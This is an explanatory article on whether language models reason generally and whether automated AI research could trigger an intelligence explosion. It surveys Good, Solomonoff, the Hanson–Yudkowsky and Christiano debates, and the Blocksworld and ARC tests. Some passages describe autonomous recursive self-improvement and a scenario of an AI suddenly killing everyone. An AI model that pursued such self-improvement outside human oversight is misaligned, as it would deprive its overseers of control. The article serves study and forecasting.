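# General reasoning in language models and whether AI progress will accelerate itself

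## What general reasoning and self-accelerating progress mean

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most intellectual work differ by decades. Much of the difference comes from disagreement over two questions: whether present AI systems can reason about problems unlike those they learned from, and whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress in AI. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called a timeline, and one argument for a short timeline involves both questions. It holds that systems that reason generally can do AI research, and that their research produces better systems, which do better research. In June 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called general reasoning a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion on a larger question. Many people who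 disagree about timelines have treated it as one since then.

### Models and scaffolds

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions or more adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. It computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and training adjusts the numbers to improve those predictions across an enormous collection of human writing. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and use tools. A reasoning model is an LLM also trained with reinforcement learning. During this training, it attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. It writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold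 runs a program that the model has written, returns the error message and lets the model try again. Claims about what "LLMs" can do are hard to compare when one person has tested a bare model and another has tested a reasoning model with a scaffold and fifty attempts.

### General reasoning

The 2024 post defines general reasoning by two abilities, thinking carefully and precisely, step by step, and doing so in novel situations. Some writers speak of planning and mainly mean the careful steps, while François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC visual puzzles, speaks of intelligence and mainly means the novelty. It is possible to have one ability without the other. A pocket calculator does long division accurately but can do little else, while a traveller in a strange city may cope well by loose guesswork. AI research needs both, because one wrong line of analysis can ruin an experiment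 on a new idea.

Each ability is a matter of degree. Carefulness can be measured by an error rate, and small error rates compound. The post recounts an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a system that gets 5% of its steps wrong will usually fail a task that needs fifteen correct steps. The chance of getting fifteen right in a row is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%. At a 1% error rate, the chance rises to 86%, with no change in the kind of thinking. This arithmetic assumes that the system never catches its own errors. Failure on long problems alone is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot reason. Novelty is also a matter of degree. LLMs trained mostly on English could translate between languages, which nobody known to the post's author had predicted, but the same generation of models failed at puzzles that a child could follow.

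People are not fully general reasoners either. The post's example is tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions. The rules fit in a sentence, but the board has 2,187 cells and 37,969 winning lines, compared with 9 and 8 in the ordinary game, and hardly anyone could play it in their head without long training or a computer's help. People tend not to count such failures. They expect any intelligence to manage the leaps that humans find easy, but see the ones humans find hard as unfair tests. A standard that no human meets doesn't help much in judging whether a machine could replace a human researcher, so the sensible comparison is with a skilled person who has paper, a computer and time.

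It is much harder to measure how far a problem departs from the training data. Outsiders seldom know what a leading model was trained on, and there is so much data that it may include near-copies of a supposedly new puzzle. Even with a full list of the training data, there would be no agreed way to measure the difference. For example, a scheduling problem about drones may have the same structure as thousands of old problems about lorries but be worded unlike any of them.

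Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by disguising familiar puzzles. They take a problem about rearranging coloured blocks and replace the ordinary words with odd ones, so that a model has to reason rather than recall. LLMs of early 2024 did far worse on the disguised versions. But the disguises were clumsy, as the post's author concedes in a footnote. One version had objects that could "feast" other objects, which is unnatural English, and another used random strings of characters that a human could barely follow. Failure on such a test may therefore reflect the disguise rather than a lack of reasoning. Reviewing the post 18 months later, its author still knew of no good account of what falls inside an LLM's training distribution, the range of examples that its training covered.

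### The argument in five steps

The argument from general reasoning to rapid progress runs as follows.

1. AI systems can reason generally, or soon will.
2. Systems that reason generally can do AI research.
3. Their research improves AI systems.
4. Each gain speeds up research by more than further gains become harder to find.
5. Progress in AI therefore becomes rapid.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about minds, namely what a system can think through and whether that is enough for research. Steps 4 and 5 are claims about economics, namely how much a given amount of research effort yields and how the yield changes as the effort grows. Step 3 involves both. A person can accept the claims about minds and reject those about economics, or the reverse. For example, someone may believe that LLMs will soon do everything a researcher does and still expect progress to slow because good ideas are running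 out. Someone else may think that a general reasoner would set off runaway progress but that no LLM will ever be one.

*General Reasoning in LLMs*, which introduces the series that began with the June 2024 post, ties step 2 closely to step 1, saying that whether LLMs can accelerate AI research depends substantially on whether they can reason in novel domains as humans do. Step 2 doesn't depend entirely on step 1, though, because a system can speed up part of the research without general reasoning. For instance, it can tune the low-level code that runs on chips, where a quick test shows whether each change helped. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate the narrow abilities that feed back into AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and allow that the narrow abilities could advance rapidly without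 the broad ones.

General reasoning may also not be enough for research. An automated AI researcher is a system that can do all the work of a human AI researcher, including choosing what to study. This requires research judgement, often called research taste, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the resources. It may also require continual learning, which means learning from experience after deployment and retaining what was learned, as an employee does when learning a job.

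Step 3 has already happened on a small scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists cases in which AI found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in running them. Most of the debate concerns such improvements. In a software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods that produce the next AI, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Such a loop can be fast. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

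The argument depends most on step 4, which is also the easiest step to overlook. The mathematician I. J. Good, who gave the argument its classic form in 1965, wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues answer that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input limits the loop. To see why, suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of software efficiency (how much a system gets done with a given amount of computing) takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many digital researchers, so the next doubling takes only three quarters as long (1.5 divided by 2), and progress speeds up. Now suppose that each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. Even with twice as many researchers, each doubling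 then takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows down although AI still does all the research.

The usual measure of this balance is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the example, r is about 1.7 in the fast case and 0.63 in the slow one. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1. Several formal models describe how AI progress feeds back into AI research. In one of them, Chan and colleagues use averages of historical estimates to find that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, though two of the three estimates behind that figure have error ranges that extend below 1.

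Even with r above 1, other limits may keep progress from becoming rapid. One is a compute bottleneck, where the computing power available for experiments limits progress however many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues also list shortages of training data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the population of digital researchers doubling repeatedly until it nears some other limit. Whether the outcome is dramatic or modest depends on how much progress comes before that limit.

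### Four outcomes

"AI is speeding up AI" can describe at least four situations. The numbers in the table are invented and show the progress made in each of four successive years, where 1 is a year's progress at the old pace.

| Outcome | What happens | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists researchers | AI takes over some tasks, but the pace of progress stays where it was | Code that took 6 hours takes 2, but the wait for chips is as long as ever: 1, 1, 1, 1 |
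| One-off speed-up | The pace rises to a higher level and stays there | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Sustained acceleration | The pace keeps rising | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 |
| Intelligence explosion | The pace keeps rising, so steeply that years of progress fit into months | 1, 3, 12, 60 |

The amount of work AI assists with is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. But suppose, again with an invented number, that writing code had taken up 30% of a research project's time. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the other 70% would remain, so the project would finish at most about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7).

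The acceleration factor measures how much AI speeds up its own progress: it is the rate of AI progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has studied Anthropic's rate of progress. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. If this means 80% of the added speed, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, and the acceleration factor is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. It would be somewhat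 higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period.

A factor of 1.7 at one date is equally consistent with a one-off speed-up, sustained acceleration or the start of an explosion. To tell them apart, we need measurements over time and a check on what else grew. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for cases where AI is enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A company that doubles its pace while multiplying its chips has not shown this. Even self-sustaining acceleration may not last, because it can come in spurts. If a piece of chip-level code runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further gains must come from elsewhere.

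Much of the confusion between the outcomes comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Its most useful meaning is a process in which each improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. Ord uses the phrase more broadly, for anything from a fixed speed multiple or a gain that soon dies away to an explosion, and he includes cases where humans still do almost all the work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in a footnote that the "self" is purely structural. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres together, rather than one program rewriting its own code. Repeated improvement alone does not meet the narrower definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, describes systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings,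 get better at making later ones. It finds no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

How much of the work humans still do and how fast progress goes are separate questions. *Iron Makes Iron* distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were for ironworkers, from strong recursion, where a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion in AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. Weak recursion could still speed up progress a great deal, and even a fully autonomous loop would slow down if r were below 1.

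An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps getting faster for a sustained period, but writers differ widely on how much acceleration that requires. Cunningham and colleagues require AI capabilities to reach infinity in finite time. This is mathematically possible if each doubling takes half as long as the last: if successive doublings took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on (invented figures), capability would pass every finite level before month 24. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the curve is a good description only until some limit slows growth. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has a much weaker definition. Its glossary describes each generation of AI building the next one faster than before, and calls the result exponential growth. But exponential growth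 means doubling at a constant interval, and AI software has improved in roughly that way for years without an explosion. Chan and colleagues use an intermediate definition, years of advances compressed into months or less, which matches the last row of the table. They leave a precise test for it to future work.

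## 1965 to 2018: would a general machine improve itself suddenly or gradually?

I. J. Good was thinking about machines that design machines more than a decade before his famous 1965 paper. In a 1951 book review, reproduced on the quotation page *recursive self-improvement*, he guessed that a machine would overtake its makers at about the point where it could program itself. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described how this could happen. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and human forms appeared only in the last million, so he thought the main problem was perhaps to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from lizard to baby would multiply the cost many times, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked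 and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning far faster progress than science had ever seen.

### Good's inference

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good compressed this into a few lines.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
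2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third line follows from the first two. If the machine is the best that people can design, and it designs better than people do, it can produce something better than itself, and so can its successor. But this doesn't determine how large each improvement is. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the original.

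Good based his expectation of large steps on a guess about costs. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the spending would produce an ultraintelligent one. In 1962 he had also said that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

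His dates were wrong. In the earlier essay he guessed 1978, and in the later one he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. He was closer about the machine itself, which he described as a vast artificial neural network, trained partly by reinforcement and fluent in ordinary language. He also saw that a machine could win at chess by memory alone, so he proposed testing programs on 1,440 shuffled starting positions to prevent a "hollow victory" from a stored opening trap. The gap in his argument about self-improvement is at step 4, whether gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding more.

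### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, turned the explosion into a calculation. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and counted the human community as 1. He let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and *R* for the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

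dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation describes a community that grows faster as each dollar buys more computing. In the second, the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. The human community alone was halving the price about every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, the price halves every two years. When the community reaches four times its original size, it halves every year. Cheaper computing pays for more machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still. The two equations combine into

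dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Since growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive *R*. An *R* of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that reaching infinity would take 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

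Solomonoff then estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the computer scientists of the day. At the existing rate of progress, the cost of those machines would fall from $100 billion to $100 million in forty years, by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives *R* = 0.1 and an infinity about 11 years later. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid, and he settled for a hundredfold growth in the community over those 11 years. Even this required the price of computing to keep falling, which had so far taken a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that for the technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

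In the second equation, Solomonoff takes it on faith that every halving of the price requires the same amount of research, four years of work by the 1985 community, however many halvings came before. If each halving takes more work than the last, the infinity comes later, if at all. His calculation is thus an exact statement of step 4 under a generous assumption, and it relies on falling hardware prices rather than on software.

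He was much less sure of the earlier steps. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which could take anything from 1 to 50 years. In early attempts at self-improvement, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several fields, had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

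### One system or many tools

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks debating whether a generally intelligent AI would improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began by arguing that people often use tools to improve other tools. Sometimes a set of tools improves together very fast, he wrote, but these bursts usually fade, and at most three in human history had been strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries, and to consider what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

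The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although he had a skilled team and had foreseen the future of computing in detail, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a few missing ideas explained this, or that seeing a modern computer would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better than Engelbart's team if this was why it failed.

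Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools helped the team but didn't improve the brains that designed them. He saw the same limit in natural selection, where each adaptation opened the way to others but the process of selection itself hardly improved. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would, in his view, have no such fixed part. Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, or secrets that don't leak. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

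Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagreed about what intelligence consists of. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky described it as mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture as mostly a matter of deep insights. If so, a single project could find the last missing insight, cross a threshold of generality and get far ahead of everyone else. If Hanson was right that competence accumulates through many small, widely shared improvements, there is no such threshold, and a project working alone would miss most of the improvements it needs.

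Engelbart is only one case, and Hanson's better evidence is the rarity of the storms. But that evidence comes from a history in which human brains always did the improving, and Yudkowsky expected that to change. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains, but as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

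The five steps don't cover one part of the debate, which is whether progress speeds up inside one laboratory or across the whole economy. The rest concerns step 4, particularly whether a system's gains improve its own research enough to keep the loop going without relying on the outside world.

### The evidence from apes

Yudkowsky returned to this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked what returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to increase its intelligence, and presented this as an open problem. Some of his evidence compared one mind with many. For example, Garry Kasparov won a chess match against "the World", a large online public that voted on its moves. Solomonoff had similarly written, in an afterthought to his essay, that two experts in one head are better than two in the same room.

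Human evolution supplied the more influential evidence. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives the usual form of the argument: our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees, yet within a geologically short time their descendants had language, science and control of much of the planet. A modest change in brains had an enormous effect, so a modest change in an AI system might too. Yudkowsky also considered the rate of change. According to his summary of the 2013 report, he asked how the history of human ancestors would have looked if extra selection for intelligence had brought diminishing returns, and whether the actual record matches.

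The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. *Changing selection pressures argument* says that evolution began selecting for scientific ability and the accumulation of culture only late, and that progress was quick once it did. Chimpanzees were selected for other things, so they are bad at science, much as greyhounds are bad sheepdogs. AI developers, by contrast, try to make systems useful all along, so they should get the equivalent of a chimpanzee that is already fairly good at science, with no sudden change of target later to cause a jump. Humans outdo chimpanzees by a smaller margin at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, which fits this account.

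The reply has a gap, because a change in selection for culture doesn't obviously explain general reasoning, which seems to have appeared in humans at about the same time as the ability to build up culture. Individual scientists and inventors have made outsized contributions, which suggests that reasoning matters in its own right. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought it likely that a few simple changes separated chimpanzees from creatures capable of culture, since otherwise humans would hardly have evolved, and asked whether people building AI would miss a change as simple and powerful. If they did, its later discovery would produce the jump that Christiano ruled out. Richard Ngo criticised the reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), but he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff and called the arguments on both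 sides speculative.

That seems about right for an argument from a single case. The case is also biased, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in his report, because only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve. The dispute bears mainly on step 1, whether general ability arrives all at once or gradually. Yudkowsky wanted the fossil record to inform step 4 too, but it helps less there, since he thought the difficulty curves for evolution and for engineers were "almost certainly different".

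### A worse version first

Christiano's other argument, in *arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), is that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a general AI would have almost as large an impact. The world would therefore be changing very fast before anyone built the full version. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

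Christiano proposed a test of the gradual view, on which world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes more than 23 years. People came to call this view "slow takeoff", though Ngo observed that the growth expected on this view is much faster than in any mainstream forecast. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

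When Yudkowsky went through the post line by line in 2021, he rejected the test as well as the conclusion. He expected output to keep growing at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so there would be no warning in the output figures. In the discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he brought up the first nuclear pile and the Wright brothers' Flyer, both of which followed worse versions that were nearly useless. A chain reaction dies away in a pile just below the critical point and grows in one just above it, and an aeroplane with slightly too little lift stays on the ground.

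These examples are consistent with Christiano's first claim, but not always with his second. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses base rates to address the question. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous pace a single advance delivers, and finds that large ones are extremely rare across technologies. AI Impacts had seen no argument that convinced it AI would be an exception, though it considers the question open. The low base rate is a good reason to favor Christiano's view, but not to be confident in it, because AI might improve itself.

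Both men thought progress would eventually become rapid (step 5), but they disagreed about when step 3 begins to matter. If Christiano is right, AI should noticeably speed up research while people still do much of the work, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it could have little visible effect until it can do nearly all of the work.

### Chollet's objections

Three months before Christiano's post, François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether. He argued that the idea came from misunderstanding both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave. His website lists the essay as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 November 2017, but his critics that December quoted the title with "Impossibility" instead.

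Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation and belongs more to a culture than to any individual. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the essay annoying but conceded that it contained some valuable critiques, and he went through its supporting points in a blog post. Chollet had cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. Aaronson called this trivial and useless for setting limits on AI, because real problems have structure that a method can exploit, and human intelligence would be impossible if they didn't. Chollet also argued that people with extremely high intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

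The point about culture is harder to dismiss, since no scientist starts from nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, answers it with the example of Go. People refined the game over many generations, but DeepMind's program reached a superhuman level within days by playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can score millions of games with very little computation. AI research has no comparably easy way to tell whether an idea is worth pursuing. These objections concern steps 1 and 2, and Chollet continued to press the first objection with the puzzle test he introduced in 2019.

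Chollet also argued that recursive self-improvement, which he accepted is possible, typically doesn't lead to explosive growth. In an interview excerpted as AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he said that no system exists in isolation, and that improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. His example was science, which produces the methods and instruments for more science but has still needed ever more effort to keep its output steady.

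This argument concerns step 4, and its strength depends on what "steady" means, because the rising effort Chollet describes is compatible with both a loop that accelerates and one that dies out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cumulative effort in a field doubles every five years while the efficiency of its technology doubles every two. The field needs ever more people to keep up the same pace, as Chollet says. But efficiency doubles 2.5 times for each doubling of effort, so r, the returns to research, is 2.5, and progress would accelerate if digital researchers did the work. If the technology instead improves by the same fixed amount each year while effort keeps doubling, r falls towards zero and the loop dies out.

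## 2019 to June 2024: tests of language models on unfamiliar problems

Step 1 of the argument, that AI systems can reason generally, became much easier to test once OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text, but it could also translate, answer trivia questions and do small sums, often after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Earlier systems had usually needed separate training for each task, and hardly anyone had expected one model to do so many. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that some people in the field were still arguing in 2020 that no pure LLM would ever correctly complete the words "Three plus five equals". It also describes a recurring pattern, for example in much of Gary Marcus's writing, of people claiming that LLMs can never do something that the next version then does.

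That record is a good reason to doubt the next claim that LLMs will never do something, but it doesn't show that they reason. A model trained on a large share of everything people have written may add three and five because it has learned to add, or because it has seen the sum many times. Bigger models are also trained on more text, so they would improve under either explanation. To separate the two, researchers needed problems where remembered examples would help little.

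### Stacking blocks under other names

A group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati looked for unfamiliar problems in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The best-known problems in PlanBench, the group's 2022 collection of tests, come from Blocksworld, where a hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, a blue block sits on an orange block, and a red and a yellow block stand beside them on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue one, so the hand has to move the blue block to the table first and then place the orange block on it.

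*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) includes this problem and a disguised copy, in which the blue block is called object b and the orange block is called object c.

| | Plain words | Disguised words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on top of orange | Object b craves object c |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| | Red, orange and yellow are on the table | Planet object a, planet object c, planet object d |
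| | Nothing is on top of red, blue or yellow | Province object a, province object b, province object d |
| Goal | Orange is on top of blue | Object c craves object b |
| Move 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Move 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Move 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Move 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The disguised version comes with complete rules. For example, the move "feast object b from object c" is allowed only if b craves c, "province" holds for b, and there is harmony. After the move, there is no harmony, b no longer craves c, and "pain object b" is true, which stands for the hand holding the blue block. Someone who treated the words as meaningless labels could solve the problem by keeping a list of what is true after each move.

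Ordinary planning programs do just this, so new names don't affect them. One of them, Fast Downward, solved all 600 test problems in about a quarter of a second each. Drew McDermott first disguised planning problems for a 1998 competition, to check that the competing programs relied only on the rules they received. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues used the disguise on LLMs for a similar reason in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Phrases such as "pick up" and "on the table" connect a problem to what a model has read about moving objects, and the disguise removes that connection without changing the problem's logic.

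GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 plain problems after seeing one worked example, and none of the disguised ones. The table shows how many the later models solved.

| Model | Plain, no example | Plain, one example | Disguised, no example | Disguised, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
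| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |

Without a worked example, LLaMA 3.1 405B scored highest on both plain problems (62.6%) and disguised ones (0.8%). Meta released it in July 2024, a month after the forum post that called generality a crux. Among models already available in June, Claude 3 Opus did best on plain problems without an example, at 59.3%, and solved no disguised ones. A follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), gives 57.6% as the best earlier result on plain problems. That is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with one worked example, and it is lower than LLaMA's score without one.

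For comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues showed 50 people an example and then gave each of them one plain problem. Of the 50, 39 (78%) found a valid plan, so Claude 3 Opus was not very far behind people on the plain version. But the study has no human score for the disguised version, which was meant to show whether the models reasoned. The group concluded that any success LLMs had at planning probably came from pattern matching, since a model that reasoned should still be able to solve the problems after the names were changed.

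### Was the disguise fair?

The June post's author had complained that the disguise used English words unnaturally, and there is some support for this. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers to the disguised problems because its safety filter rated the text as possibly dangerous. The filter was evidently triggered by the ordinary meanings of words like "attack" and "pain", which had nothing to do with the puzzle. The group also tried random strings of letters and digits, which have no misleading meanings, but GPT-4 did no better with those. It solved 12 of 600 problems when given an example and none without one. Random strings are also hard for people to follow, so this result doesn't fully answer the complaint.

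As a better check, the group explained in one version of the prompt that "province" means that nothing is on top of the block, that "feast" means unstacking, and so on, and suggested that GPT-4 translate the problem into blocks and translate the answer back. GPT-4 is good at translation and solved about 35% of the plain problems, so it should have scored close to 35% here if the strange words were the only difficulty, but it scored only 10%.

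The standard prompt also discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning, because it told the model to "just give the actions in the plan". When the researchers showed GPT-4 an example that listed the state of the blocks before and after every action, and asked it to do the same, it solved 54 disguised problems instead of 26, which is still only 9%. They also took 50 plain problems that GPT-4 had failed and had a checking program point out the errors in each attempt, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 ended up solving 41 of these, but only 5 of 50 disguised problems.

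These results suggest that the bad wording explains a small part of the drop. The models of early 2024 could not reliably track a changing situation from stated rules alone, at least when they wrote little or nothing down. The wording did not make the problems impossible for an LLM, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 52.8% of the same disguised problems in September 2024. The June post suggested repeating the experiment with names that make natural English, which would have been a fairer test of the earlier models.

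### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

It is unclear how much a disguised problem still resembles the original. François Chollet instead wrote new problems based on a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as board games. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can get a system to any level of skill at a task, so its score is poor evidence of how well it would handle other tasks.

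Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His measure takes into account the range of tasks, how far each task departs from what the system already knows, the knowledge the system starts with, and the experience it gets. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it manages harder generalisation with less knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. A skill test would give them the same mark, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, quotes him as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. One speaker in the dialogue doubts that this efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence, which is enough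 to justify testing it.

The same 2019 paper introduced such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later called ARC-AGI-1. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chollet designed its 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept some hidden so that nobody could train on them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, often three, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply that rule to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid has several coloured shapes, and each second grid keeps only the largest. The new grid has different shapes in different places, and the correct answer keeps only its largest. An answer earns credit only if every cell is right.

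The puzzles use no language and little acquired knowledge. Chollet tried to restrict them to concepts people have from birth or infancy, such as objects, numbers and simple shapes. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so solving one doesn't reveal the rule for the next. This makes it difficult, though not impossible, to improve at ARC by training on more data.

Ordinary LLMs did badly on the public evaluation puzzles in mid-2024. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* reports 9% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. Chollet put the average for people recruited online at about 85%, though paid online workers may not represent people in general. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had the best score on the hidden puzzles, 34%. They trained an LLM on millions of artificial ARC-like puzzles, then trained it a little more on the demonstrations in each test puzzle. Their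 result is hard to classify under Chollet's definition because training on millions of puzzles looks like gaining skill through extensive practice, but the extra training on each test puzzle is a way of learning something new from three examples. By 2026, reasoning models had come close to solving all of ARC-AGI-1, as *PotARCin* (2026) notes, and ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 had been released.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

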